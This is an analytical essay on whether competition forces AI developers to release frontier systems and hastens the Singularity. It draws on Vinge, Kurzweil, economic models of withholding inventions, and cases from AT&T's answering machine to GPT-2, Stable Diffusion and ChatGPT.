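# Does market competition force AI developers to release transformative technology, and does it speed up the Singularity?

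## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

An old argument about artificial intelligence is that no company can keep a breakthrough to itself for long, because a rival will soon release something similar. On this view, competition forces companies to release what they build, which speeds up later developments. We call this the competition argument.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) gave an example from one of his companies, which sold speech-recognition software. Every slightly better version raised sales. The three main firms that survived stayed very close in quality, while a few that fell behind went bankrupt or closed. The company could sell its previous version for perhaps a quarter of the current one's price, and it could not even give away a version two generations old. In that market, a firm that held back its best software would have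 had nothing anyone wanted to buy after its rivals had released two new versions.

The competition argument extends this pattern from dictation programs to machines that could transform the whole economy. In late 2026 the leading AI companies hold models stronger than the ones they sell. If the argument is right, that gap should be small and short-lived. Otherwise, the few firms that built the most capable machines may keep them to themselves for long periods.

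### The Singularity and other terms

The argument ends in the Singularity, the point at which machines more intelligent than humans drive technological change too fast for humans to foresee. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) set out the idea at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He had already been using the idea for a decade. His list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first printed mention of it to a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops giving a usable value, often because it goes to infinity. Here the function is the rate of progress, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains.

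Kurzweil thinks that rate would stay finite but grow so large that people with unaided brains could no longer follow events. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential feature of the Singularity. Without it, he thought, fast progress would only produce inventions that society never properly absorbed. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, whereas Kurzweil expects an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045.

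Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is supposed to drive the process. Vinge quotes a 1965 description of this loop by I. J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design better machines than humans can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a 1970s essay by the roboticist Hans Moravec, describes a more mundane version in which cheap machines take jobs as programmers and engineers, work on their own software and hardware, and produce successors that are smarter and cost less.

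A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Withholding means that a developer doesn't offer a finished system to the public, even if it uses the system itself. In a staged release, the developer gives access to a few selected users first and to the public later. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because the developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer has no practical way to recall them.

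### Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

The claim that rivalry makes thinking machines unstoppable is older than Vinge's paper. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, expected intelligent machines to outcompete human beings, and asked why any sane person would hurry towards them. He answered that societies and economies face evolutionary pressure just as organisms do. If the United States alone halted technological development, he argued, it would soon succumb to the Soviet military or to the economic success of its trading partners, and the ideals behind the halt would be lost too.

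Moravec argued differently about a halt by the whole human race. He thought such an agreement very unlikely, but his main objection was that it would be fatal, because sooner or later a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would strike a civilisation that had not grown strong enough to survive it. This is a reason not to want restraint, but it does not show that restraint would break down.

Vinge made the stronger claim that no one could choose to avoid the Singularity if it was technically possible. He allowed that it might not be, for instance if hardware stopped improving in the early 2000s because people failed to automate the ever more complex work of designing it. Otherwise, he expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He thought the competitive advantage of each advance in automation, which he called "economic, military,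 even artistic", was so compelling that forbidding such advances by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Vinge offered little evidence for that claim. His dates rested on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Those figures concern whether anyone could build the machines, not whether a ban would fail. The only ban he cited is fictional, from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, and he named no real technology that one country banned and another then took up. His claim rested on reasoning about incentives, and it may still be correct. He thought people could not prevent the Singularity but could influence the conditions under which it began.

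Kurzweil moved the argument from nations to firms. He wrote that machines with human-level intelligence would come from millions of small advances, each of which pays for itself. To stop them, people would have to "repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition".

He had more evidence than Vinge. Besides the story of the surviving speech-recognition companies, he reports that a program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000 in 1985, while one with 100,000 words cost $50 in 2000. He also gives investment figures. In 1974, when he started his first reading-machine company, only about half a dozen high-technology firms went public. By his count, the number of such deals rose a hundredfold over the next 25 years. Venture capital for high technology grew from just over $1 billion in 1995 to about $15 billion in 1999. These figures show growing investment in development, but they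 stop near the top of the dot-com boom. The speech-recognition story bears more directly on release, but it is a founder's recollection of a single industry. Each version in that industry was only slightly better than the last, so nobody had a breakthrough to withhold.

Kurzweil added a small mathematical model of why progress accelerates. Let *V* be the computing power that a given sum of money buys, *W* the world's accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and *N* the amount people spend on computation. The model makes two assumptions:

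- Computing power is proportional to knowledge: *V* = *c*₁*W*.
- Knowledge grows in proportion to the computing that people pay for: d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*.

Substituting the first line into the second makes the growth of *W* depend on *W* itself, so with constant spending, knowledge grows exponentially. If spending also rises exponentially, the growth rate does too, and Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth.

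These equations do not include the number of competing firms. Rivalry can affect them only through *N*, as a reason why people keep spending more. Kurzweil makes that link in prose, writing that a competitive marketplace is what drives technology forward. He later described his law of accelerating returns as "fundamentally an economic theory", in a line from his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that TCS Daily (2005) quoted. But the model takes rising expenditure as given, so it gives the same result for a market of ten rivals and a monopoly with the same budget.

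His position on restraint was also milder than the line about capitalism suggests. In part of the essay he answers the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had called in Wired (2000) for relinquishing some dangerous technologies. Kurzweil replied that giving up technological advance would be "economic suicide", and that banning a whole field would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. But he accepted what he called "fine grained" relinquishment. His example was a proposed guideline for nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules), under which researchers would agree not to develop devices that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Holding back one AI model while selling others is much closer to following that guideline than to repealing capitalism.

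### The four premises

Moravec and Vinge wrote about countries and laws, and Kurzweil wrote about a whole economy. Applying the argument to a single company with a finished AI system requires stating four premises.

1. **Matching.** Rivals can soon build what the first firm has built.
2. **Payoff.** Releasing the system earns the firm more than withholding it.
3. **No restraint.** No rule or agreement prevents the release.
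4. **Acceleration.** Rivalry speeds up further progress.

The premises of matching, payoff and no restraint together support the conclusion that competition forces release. The claim about the Singularity also needs acceleration. Vinge's sentence about bans contains versions of the first three premises. He assumes matching when he refers to "someone else", and the compelling advantage and the futility of laws correspond to payoff and no restraint. For acceleration he relied mostly on machines that design better machines, which could happen inside one laboratory as well as among many competitors.

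Each of the four premises can fail while the other three hold. In the speech-recognition market, for example, suppose one of the three firms had found a method that the other two needed ten years to reproduce. The matching lag, which is the time between the first demonstration of a capability and a rival's system that equals it, would have been ten years. The firm might well have sold its product at once because selling was profitable, but no rival would have forced it to, and it could have waited for most of a decade.

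Suppose the firm again has close rivals, but now earns more by running its recogniser on its own premises and selling typed transcripts to hospitals than by selling the program. Competitors can match the software and no law forbids its sale, but the payoff condition fails, so the firm doesn't release the program. Matching and payoff are easy to confuse because fear of losing customers to a rival is a common reason to release, but in this case the rival's product doesn't change which business earns more.

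Restraint could come from outside or from within the industry. A regulator might require a licence to sell a recogniser above some level of accuracy, or the three surviving firms might agree to hold the next version for a year. Either measure could keep the product off the market even if every firm had it ready and stood to gain by selling it.

The premise that people most often leave unstated is that competition speeds up progress towards the Singularity. All three firms might rush each version to market while the underlying science moved no faster than before, because their engineers spent the time copying one another's features. Competition would then have forced release, as the argument predicts, without bringing the Singularity any nearer.

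### Developing, using and releasing

The word "force" is also ambiguous. Competition can push a firm to develop a technology, use it, or release it, and people who make the competition argument tend to treat these as the same thing.

A firm has to develop a system if being the only one without it would put it at too great a disadvantage. It has to use the system if rivals who use theirs work faster or more cheaply. Neither pressure forces it to release the system to customers. It has to do that only if it would lose more by keeping the system off the market than by selling it. AI developers can respond to the pressure to use their models without releasing them, through internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own model for its own work, including AI research.

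The early statements mostly concern development and use rather than release. In Moravec's scenario, the United States falls to Soviet weapons, which the Soviet Union has to build and be ready to fire but does not have to sell. Vinge's claim that someone else will "get" the technology first comes true as soon as someone has it, even if the public never does. Only Kurzweil's example extends to release, because the speech-recognition firms in it survived by selling each new version.

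*Policy and Prospects*, a chapter on nanotechnology that the Foresight Institute hosts on its website, describes a scenario in which fierce competition speeds up development but the public receives no product. Trade disputes sour relations between countries, and economic rivalry keeps research secret along national lines. Military planners then prepare for what other countries could do, whatever those countries intend. Advanced nanotechnology arrives as weapons in the middle of an arms race, when it might have arrived as medicine or a source of new wealth. The scenario is coherent, but it is imaginary and proves nothing about what would really happen.

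The effect on the Singularity depends heavily on which of these pressures matters most. A developer that withholds its best system slows progress if that progress comes mainly from many firms and customers building on each new model. But if progress comes mainly from recursive self-improvement, the developer only needs to use the system itself, and competition could hasten the Singularity even if the system is never sold.

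## When does a firm profit from holding back its own invention?

A firm with nothing else to sell has a strong incentive to release a good invention. If it already earns money from an older product, its incentive also depends on how much of that money the new product would replace and whether another firm could launch it first. Economists have modelled both factors since the 1960s, and their models show when the payoff premise holds.

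### The replacement effect

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked whether the same cost-cutting invention would earn its inventor more in a competitive industry or in a monopoly. In the competitive industry, the inventor charges many firms a royalty. In the monopoly, only the monopolist can invent.

Suppose an incumbent earns a profit of 60 from its old product, and a new product would earn 100 for a sole seller. (The numbers in this and later examples are illustrative.) An entrant with no old product would gain 100, but the incumbent would gain only 40 because the new profit replaces the 60 it already had. If launching the product cost 50, the entrant would launch it and the incumbent would not. Economists later named this the replacement effect. The more common term in business is cannibalisation, which means that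 a firm's new product takes sales from its old one.

Arrow proved the result for inventions of any size. Let *c* and *c*′ be the cost of making one unit, and *P* and *P*′ a monopolist's profits, before and after the invention.

- **Large inventions.** If costs fall so far that even a monopolist would now charge less than *c*, the inventor in the competitive industry can set a royalty that collects the full monopoly profit, *P*′. The monopolist gains only *P*′ − *P*.
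- **Small inventions.** Competing firms can always go back to the old method, so the royalty cannot exceed the saving, *c* − *c*′. The inventor collects that saving on everything the competitive industry sells. A monopolist sells fewer units in order to keep its price up, so it gains less.

The two incentives never differ by more than *P*, the profit from the old product. Arrow also showed that their ratio shrinks as the invention gets bigger. If the new product in the example earned 1,000 instead of 100, the incumbent would gain 940 and the entrant 1,000, a difference that would rarely change a decision. The replacement effect is therefore a weak reason to hold back a technology that could transform the economy, unless the old business is enormous too.

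The result is also narrower than people often assume. Arrow defined a monopoly as a firm that no newcomer can challenge. He counted a temporary lead that rivals could end by innovating as closer to competition, so a company a few months ahead of its rivals is not the monopolist in his model. His proof also concerns cheaper ways of making an existing product. For new products, *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that the ranking can reverse. In one of its models, a firm that sells both the old and the new product gains more from innovating than a firm whose rival sells the old one, but only if the new product is the better of the two. A plausible reason is that a firm selling both can keep the old product from undercutting the new one, whereas a rival would cut the old product's price.

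### The efficiency effect

The monopolist in Arrow's model faces no risk that someone else will make the invention. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 with a model in which a newcomer could make it.

Now suppose that if the entrant launches the new product, the incumbent's profit falls to 20 and the entrant earns 50. The incumbent can no longer count on keeping its 60, so it has to choose between earning 100 by launching first and earning 20 after the entrant does. Launching first is worth 80 to the incumbent and only 50 to the entrant, so the incumbent would outbid the entrant for the invention.

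The threat of entry reverses the result because the incumbent can no longer count on keeping its old profit if it holds back. The incumbent has more to gain than the entrant whenever a sole seller would earn more than two competitors combined. Here 100 is more than 20 plus 50, and the same is true in most markets because competitors cut their prices. Economists call this the efficiency effect. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum summarises the argument that the incumbent patents the invention before anyone else can, and the industry tends to remain a monopoly of the same firm.

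Other economists soon questioned two of the assumptions. Gilbert and Newbery's proof treats invention as certain, so the firm that spends more gets the patent. Reinganum instead let success depend partly on luck, and many later models of patent races start from that assumption. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the result also requires patents to stay with their first owner. In the example, the two firms would earn 70 between them if an entrant won the patent and used it, while the incumbent alone could earn 100. Both would gain if the entrant sold the patent to the incumbent for between 50 and 80. Salant concluded that if firms can sell patents, entrants who are better at research always win the race, and incumbents have no need to patent first.

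On either account the incumbent can end up owning the invention, but it may not sell it. Suppose launching the new product costs 45, for new factories and training. A sole seller would then make 55, which is less than the 60 it makes from the old product. The entrant would still launch, because it would make a profit of 5. The incumbent's best choice is to get the patent and leave it unused. It then keeps its 60 instead of falling to 20, so the unused patent is worth 40 to it. The threat of entry makes the incumbent acquire the invention sooner, but customers don't get the new product. Norbäck, Olofsson and Persson (2020) credit Gilbert and Newbery with showing that a firm may develop such "sleeping patents" to protect its market.

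A firm can also leave a patent unused without wanting to block anyone. Weeds (1999), in *Sleeping Patents and Compulsory Licensing*, modelled a firm that is uncertain about both its market and its technology. Such a firm may do best to create a technology and then wait, because it can still launch later but may not recover the cost of a failed launch.

Holding back an invention works only while nobody else can use it, and Arrow doubted that any law could guarantee this. Using knowledge in production reveals some of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Without legal protection, the owner cannot safely sell the knowledge, because the first buyer could copy it at almost no cost. The owner can keep an effective monopoly only by using the knowledge instead of selling it. Arrow thought such a monopoly might not be worth much, since other firms might make better use of the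 knowledge. That drawback would be smaller for an AI system that could do many kinds of work for its owner.

### How long to wait

Many firms have already decided to release a product and only have to choose when. Imagine a firm that could launch now but would like three more months of testing. Each month of delay costs it 3 in lost sales, and being beaten to market would cost it another 30. If *h* is the chance in any month that a rival launches first, the expected cost of waiting is

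3 × 3 + 30 × [1 − (1 − *h*)³].

The expression in square brackets is the chance that a rival launches during the three months. For simplicity, the firm bears the full 9 for the delay even if a rival launches early.

| Monthly chance of being beaten | Chance over three months | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | about 13 |
| 14% | 36% | about 20 |
| 50% | 88% | about 35 |

Suppose the extra testing would save the firm 20 by catching faults that would otherwise lead to refunds, lawsuits or a damaged reputation. The firm waits if the rival has a 5% chance of launching each month and launches if that chance is 50%, with the switch at about 14%. The product and the benefit of testing are the same throughout, so with these numbers the threat of a rival is enough to make the firm release early, as the competition argument claims.

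Competition no longer forces a firm to release its invention if waiting is valuable enough. A firm that would save 40 by testing first should wait even if a rival is certain to beat it to market, because being beaten would cost it at most 39.

The chance of being beaten also depends on what the rival decides to do, as well as what it can build. Suppose two firms have equally good products and both would like to test for longer. Both will wait if each expects the other to wait, because the risk then seems low, but both will launch if each expects the other to launch. The same technology and payoffs can therefore lead to a long delay or a rush, and a single launch can turn the delay into a rush. Google, for example, held back a chatbot until after a competitor had released one.

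### Bell Labs and magnetic recording

AT&T, which had a monopoly on the American telephone system, closely resembled the secure monopolist in Arrow's model. In the 1930s its research arm, Bell Laboratories, developed magnetic sound recording, and AT&T kept it off the market. In 1993 the historian Mark Clark published an account of this based on the company's archives.

*Better, Faster, Cheaper* (Saunders and Levine, 2004) summarises earlier findings on Bell Labs' recording research. Bell Labs decided to fund the research in 1930, and outside firms, including the Dictaphone Corporation, pressed it to produce recorders. In 1934 the engineer Clarence Hickman built a telephone answering machine that worked in laboratory tests and limited field trials. For six months that year, callers to Bell Labs heard a recorded greeting and could leave a message, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the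 Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*.

AT&T's managers then abandoned commercial development because they thought people would telephone less if the person at the other end might be recording. An executive had written in 1930 that such a device "would greatly restrict the use of the telephone". Communications of the ACM's *Bell Labs and Centralized Innovation* describes two fears. Business people might worry that a recorded conversation could undo a written contract, and callers with something indecent or dishonest to discuss would stay off the line.

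Accounts differ on how much business AT&T thought was at risk. Communications of the ACM reports an estimate that about two-thirds of all calls were indecent or dubious. According to Smithsonian magazine, a company that had tried to sell recorders claimed that AT&T feared losing up to a third of its business. Even the lower figure was probably far more than AT&T could have earned from answering machines. Saunders and Levine report other motives too. The managers wanted to keep equipment they did not control off their lines, and they knew that expanding into new markets would attract antitrust scrutiny.

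This differs slightly from the replacement effect, because an answering machine is not a substitute for a telephone call. AT&T expected the answering machine to shrink its main business and bring in little to make up for it. In the example's terms, releasing the product would have left the sole seller with less than 60.

AT&T could also keep rivals out. Recording History's *AT&T’s Response* describes how in 1936 AT&T began to let customers forward calls to switchboards, where operators wrote down messages. For some years AT&T and its federal regulator forbade customers to use answering machines made by other companies.

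Rivals had meanwhile matched the underlying tape-recording technology in about a year. The German company AEG showed a magnetic tape recorder at the Berlin Radio Show in August 1935, according to the Computer History Museum's *1935*, and had its first commercial success with a 1938 model. This competition put little pressure on AT&T, because competitors were not allowed to connect answering machines to its telephone lines.

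The delay lasted 17 to 19 years, counting from Hickman's prototype. Smithsonian magazine says that AT&T offered the technology to customers 17 years after the 1934 trial, or about 1951. A note in *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* (1995), a history of an earlier Danish recorder, says that magnetic answering machines first went on sale in the United States in 1953. Communications of the ACM puts the delay at almost 50 years by counting to the 1980s, when the machines first sold widely, but a decision made in the 1930s can hardly explain all of that time.

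The US government did most to end the delay. During the Second World War it paid the Armour Research Foundation and the Brush Development Company to develop magnetic recorders and supply them to the military. According to Saunders and Levine, this later stimulated consumer demand and created markets for AT&T's competitors. German tape technology also reached the United States after the war. But AT&T had not shut the technology out completely. Lemelson-MIT's *Semi Begun* notes that in the 1930s Brush was already making tape recorders in cooperation with Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm.

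Hickman published a technical account of recording on magnetic tape in Bell's own journal in 1937, so AT&T withheld the product more than the knowledge behind it. Popular versions of the story exaggerate the secrecy. Communications of the ACM says that AT&T concealed Hickman's research so effectively that it came to light only in the 1990s, and Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years* quotes Clark as writing that senior managers hid the laboratory's successes.

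Technical problems also caused some of the delay. MIT Technology Review's *Making Steel Speak* attributes magnetic recording's slow start mainly to the solid steel used in early machines, which had poor magnetic properties. Bell Labs also recorded on steel tape, while AEG's coated tape was much cheaper and sounded better. The American company that tried to sell the Danish recorder decades earlier sold no more than about 170 machines, a failure that *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* blames partly on bad management. Even if AT&T had wanted to sell answering machines in 1934, they might have been expensive and unpopular.

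AT&T's main fear turned out to be wrong, since people kept using the telephone after recorders became common. In a competitive market, another firm's sales might have exposed the mistake within a few years. AT&T had no such competitor, so the mistake could last much longer.

### Kodak's digital camera

Kodak had more to fear from competitors. In 1975 its engineer Steven Sasson built a working digital camera. Kodak made its money from film, photographic paper and chemicals, and customers with digital cameras would need much less of these, so the replacement effect applied directly. The company patented the design but did not sell a digital camera until 1991, when it launched an expensive model for professionals.

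Kodak withheld a usable product for less than those sixteen years. The 1975 prototype took black-and-white pictures of about 10,000 pixels and needed 23 seconds to record each one on a cassette tape. Nobody would have given up film for it, and image sensors still needed years of improvement by many companies, so in 1975 Kodak was holding back only an early lead in the technology.

Kodak also could not stop others from developing digital photography. A small company called Dycam was selling a digital camera in the United States by about 1990, and Japanese electronics firms later helped turn digital cameras into a mass-market product. Kodak filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012. If digital cameras could have earned Kodak nearly as much as film did, it may have erred by comparing them with a film profit of 60 instead of the 20 that competitors would leave it. But if digital cameras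 were always going to be a low-margin business, selling film for as long as possible may have been the better choice, even for a company that correctly predicted film's decline.

### Hard disk makers

In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) studied makers of hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998, when desktop computers switched from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. He concluded that cannibalisation explains at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents, who already made the older drives, and entrants. His method separated the effect of cannibalisation from other causes of delay, such as technical problems or slow management, which histories of single companies cannot do.

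For the 2013 working version of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami built a record of the world's hard disk drive makers from an annual trade publication. Over five generations of drives, only about half of the incumbents ever moved to a new generation, and they did so about two years after the entrants.

Igami then built a model of the switch to 3.5-inch drives. Each year in the model, incumbents decide whether to leave the industry, keep making their old drives or pay to adopt the new ones, and potential entrants decide whether to enter. Every firm considers what the others are likely to do. Igami estimated demand and production costs from prices and sales, then found the adoption costs that best explained the firms' actual choices.

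After fitting the model, he could remove one motive at a time and rerun the history. He measured the gap as the difference between the share of entrants and the share of incumbents that had adopted the new drives, averaged over the first half of the period. In the fitted model, the gap was 10.3 percentage points.

To remove cannibalisation, he split each incumbent into two independent firms, one selling old drives and the other free to launch new ones. The gap fell by about half, to 5.3 points. To remove the motive to get in before rivals, he had firms assume they could not influence the number of competitors. The gap rose to 16.5 points. So the replacement effect did hold incumbents back in this industry, and the threat of rivals did hurry them along, but not by enough to close the gap.

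Higher costs do not explain the incumbents' delay. Adopting the new drives cost an incumbent 1.99 in the model's units and an entrant 4.60, although the entrant's figure includes the cost of joining the industry. When Igami gave both groups the same cost, the adoption gap between them grew to 51.7 points.

Competition pushed incumbents to release the new drives while being early was still an advantage, but that pressure also faded quickly. In the fitted model, the share of remaining incumbents that adopted the drives in a given year peaked at 37% around 1988 and then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making 3.5-inch drives, so the incumbents that had waited could no longer profit by joining them.

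These estimates depend on strong assumptions, including that every firm correctly foresaw demand and costs. They also concern a technology whose next steps the whole industry already knew, so no firm was hiding a finished breakthrough. The incumbents instead delayed developing and selling a product that everyone expected.

The two-year lag is still far shorter than AT&T's delay of 17 years or more, which fits the theory. Over 23 years, 178 firms made hard drives, and computer makers could buy from whichever had the best one. An incumbent that held back delayed only its own product. Entrants sold 3.5-inch drives anyway, and the firms that made only the older kind had disappeared by the end of the 1990s. Saunders and Levine, who collected about forty cases of suppressed technology, also expected suppression mostly in markets with few sellers. Their cases seemed to support this, but the two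 lacked the market data to be sure.

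## How long did earlier AI systems stay withheld?

Between 2011 and 2022, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each finished at least one system and kept it from the public. In each case, another organisation offered something comparable, from three months to more than eight years later. AI developers have had less warning of what was coming than hard disk makers, who knew years ahead which drives would come next. Some AI developers learned what was possible only when a competitor showed it.

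### Google's face search

In May 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, told a conference that the company had built face-recognition technology and then withheld it. As far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop. He was worried about privacy and thought people could use it in a "very bad way as well as a very good way", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* The Star Tribune reported that Schmidt told a university audience the system had a 50% chance of naming someone photographed from the front if at least 13 pictures of that person were online.

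Google held the technology back even though Schmidt expected another company to offer it. Newser's *Google* (2011) quotes him predicting that "some company, by the way, is going to cross that line".

The prediction took almost five years to come true. In early 2016 a Russian start-up, NTechLab, launched FindFace, an app that matched photographs of strangers to profiles on one social network. A tool that covered much of the web became known only in January 2020. *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It* (Hill, 2020) described Clearview AI, a small company that had collected more than three billion images and was supplying its app to hundreds of law enforcement agencies. Clearview had been supplying the app for some time before the article appeared, so the true lag is somewhat shorter than the dates suggest.

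Technical difficulty does not explain such a long gap. Hill, in *A secretive startup's quest to end privacy through facial recognition*, writes that Clearview was not a technological breakthrough. By 2017, Facebook had also built a tool that could identify strangers, and it too kept the tool internal. So for years, the firms best able to match Google had the same reasons to hold back. Clearview, much like the entrant in Arrow's model, had no famous brand to damage and no other business to protect.

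Stanford CIS, a law centre that posted extracts from Hill's 2020 article, quotes two professors. Woodrow Hartzog said people had relied on the industry to police itself, but "now those dams are breaking because there is so much money on the ...". He thought only a ban would work. Al Gidari expected many more such companies because "there is no monopoly on math".

Google did not release a face search of its own, even though customers were paying for a rival's. It bought a face-recognition company, PittPatt, within months of Schmidt's remarks and later used the technology to sort people's own photographs. But in 2018 it said it would not sell a general face-recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions.

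### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in a text. It could continue a prompt for a page or more. The company released a version with 124 million parameters and a paper about the method, but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave fake news, impersonation and spam as reasons for withholding it.

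OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped that few would do so at first, giving the field time to discuss the risks. After initially refusing to release the full model, it released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, about nine months after the announcement.

Others matched GPT-2 well before then. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. None had released a full-size model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Allen Institute for AI had explicitly copied OpenAI's staged approach. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a version of its model that was as small as those already available. Connor Leahy, a student who had trained his own copy, explained in *Addendum*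 that he would withhold it even though it was imperfect, because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better one.

So for several months rivals had met the matching premise and nobody had been forced to release anything. That changed within days of OpenAI's August update, when Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published *OpenGPT-2*, a full-size replication built by two master's students with no previous experience of language modelling. They adapted the code for another model, Grover, and estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. Their model scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran. They argued that anyone could do the same, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

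The order of events was probably not an accident. If *n* groups can match a system and each has a chance *q* of releasing it in the next six months, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 10%, the chance of release is 41% with five groups and 88% with twenty. The system can still come out when every group is quite cautious, because its release depends on the least cautious one. The formula assumes that the groups choose independently, but the GPT-2 groups were watching OpenAI and one another, which probably made their restraint last longer than the formula implies.

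It is less clear that the replications made OpenAI release the full model. When it released the 355-million-parameter version in May, it listed the likelihood that others would replicate the model among its considerations. By November people could download larger models than GPT-2, but OpenAI said it had continued with its original plan. It had found no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already released, so releasing the full model added little risk. The replications made release less harmful, since the capability was already available, but OpenAI was not selling GPT-2 and lost no customers while it waited.

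Researchers disagreed about what the delay had achieved. In OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Irene Solaiman and colleagues defended staged release because it gave time between model releases to study risks and benefits. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported other views. Vanya Cohen, one of the two students, thought withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. The engineer Chip Huyen thought staged release had not been very useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent.

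Even a successful delay would not have lasted long. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that by 2024 a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20 to train from scratch. The students' version cost 2,500 times as much in 2019.

### The image generators of 2022

Three years later, OpenAI and Google each restricted access to a program that generates pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI showed DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and gave access to 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, then to another 1,000 people a week. Google announced Imagen in May and gave no one outside the company access. Imagen scored better than DALL-E 2 on a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones (7.27 against 10.39, where lower is better).

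Google Research explained on its *Imagen* website why it withheld the program. People could misuse it, and it had learned from a huge collection of web pages known to contain pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In the team's own tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when showing people in different professions.

The model that matched DALL-E came from a much smaller organisation, Stability AI. According to its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, researchers at the company Runway and at a Munich university led the model's development, and Stability AI first offered it to other researchers. On 22 August it opened the model to everyone. Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the important difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing". Anyone with a good enough graphics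 card could download the model and run it at home. Under the licence in Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, users could use the model commercially and were responsible for using it ethically and legally. The software included a filter for unwanted images, but users could adjust it.

Stable Diffusion appeared about four and a half months after DALL-E 2 and three months after Imagen. It may not have matched Imagen's quality. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), Google's paper on Imagen, human raters preferred Imagen's pictures to those of latent diffusion, the earlier method Stable Diffusion was built on. But users could not choose Imagen. For the matching premise to matter commercially, a rival only needs to offer a substitute that customers will accept.

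OpenAI was already widening access to DALL·E before Stable Diffusion came out. On 20 July 2022, it began inviting a million people from the waiting list and charging for extra pictures (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). On 28 September, five weeks after Stable Diffusion's public release, it opened DALL·E to anyone who signed up (*DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). OpenAI said that months of real use had allowed it to build better filters. That explanation is plausible, but so is competitive pressure, since a waiting list makes little sense when a free alternative exists, and the dates fit both.

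Google moved much more slowly. In November 2022 it announced two text-to-image demos for its AI Test Kitchen app, one for designing an imaginary city and the other for designing a monster, according to 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos* (2022). Some business customers and testers got more access in 2023. Google added image generation to its chatbot on 1 February 2024, the date of its post *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). By then Stable Diffusion had been free to download for more than 17 months.

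### LaMDA, Claude and ChatGPT

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for open-ended conversation, in May 2021, and warned that such models can pick up biases, repeat hateful speech and spread false information. The public could not try LaMDA until August 2022, and then only through three narrow demonstrations in the AI Test Kitchen. On 30 November 2022, about 18 months after Google's announcement, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which anyone with a free account could use to discuss almost anything.

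Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and began giving the public access in March, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. The first version of Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, so Google was releasing a form of the technology it had withheld. Its earlier worries still applied. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day.

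The replacement effect probably explains why Google hurried to release a chatbot but not an image generator. Most of its revenue came from advertisements, especially those next to search results. A chatbot that answers questions directly might reduce the number of searches, so Google had a reason to wait while no one else offered a good one. Once ChatGPT was available, waiting no longer protected that revenue. Image generators didn't threaten search in this way, so a rival's release of one changed Google's incentives much less.

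Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, also had a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. The company wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up the development of AI capabilities. It released Claude that same month, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. Anthropic faced a similar decision in 2026 over Claude Mythos.

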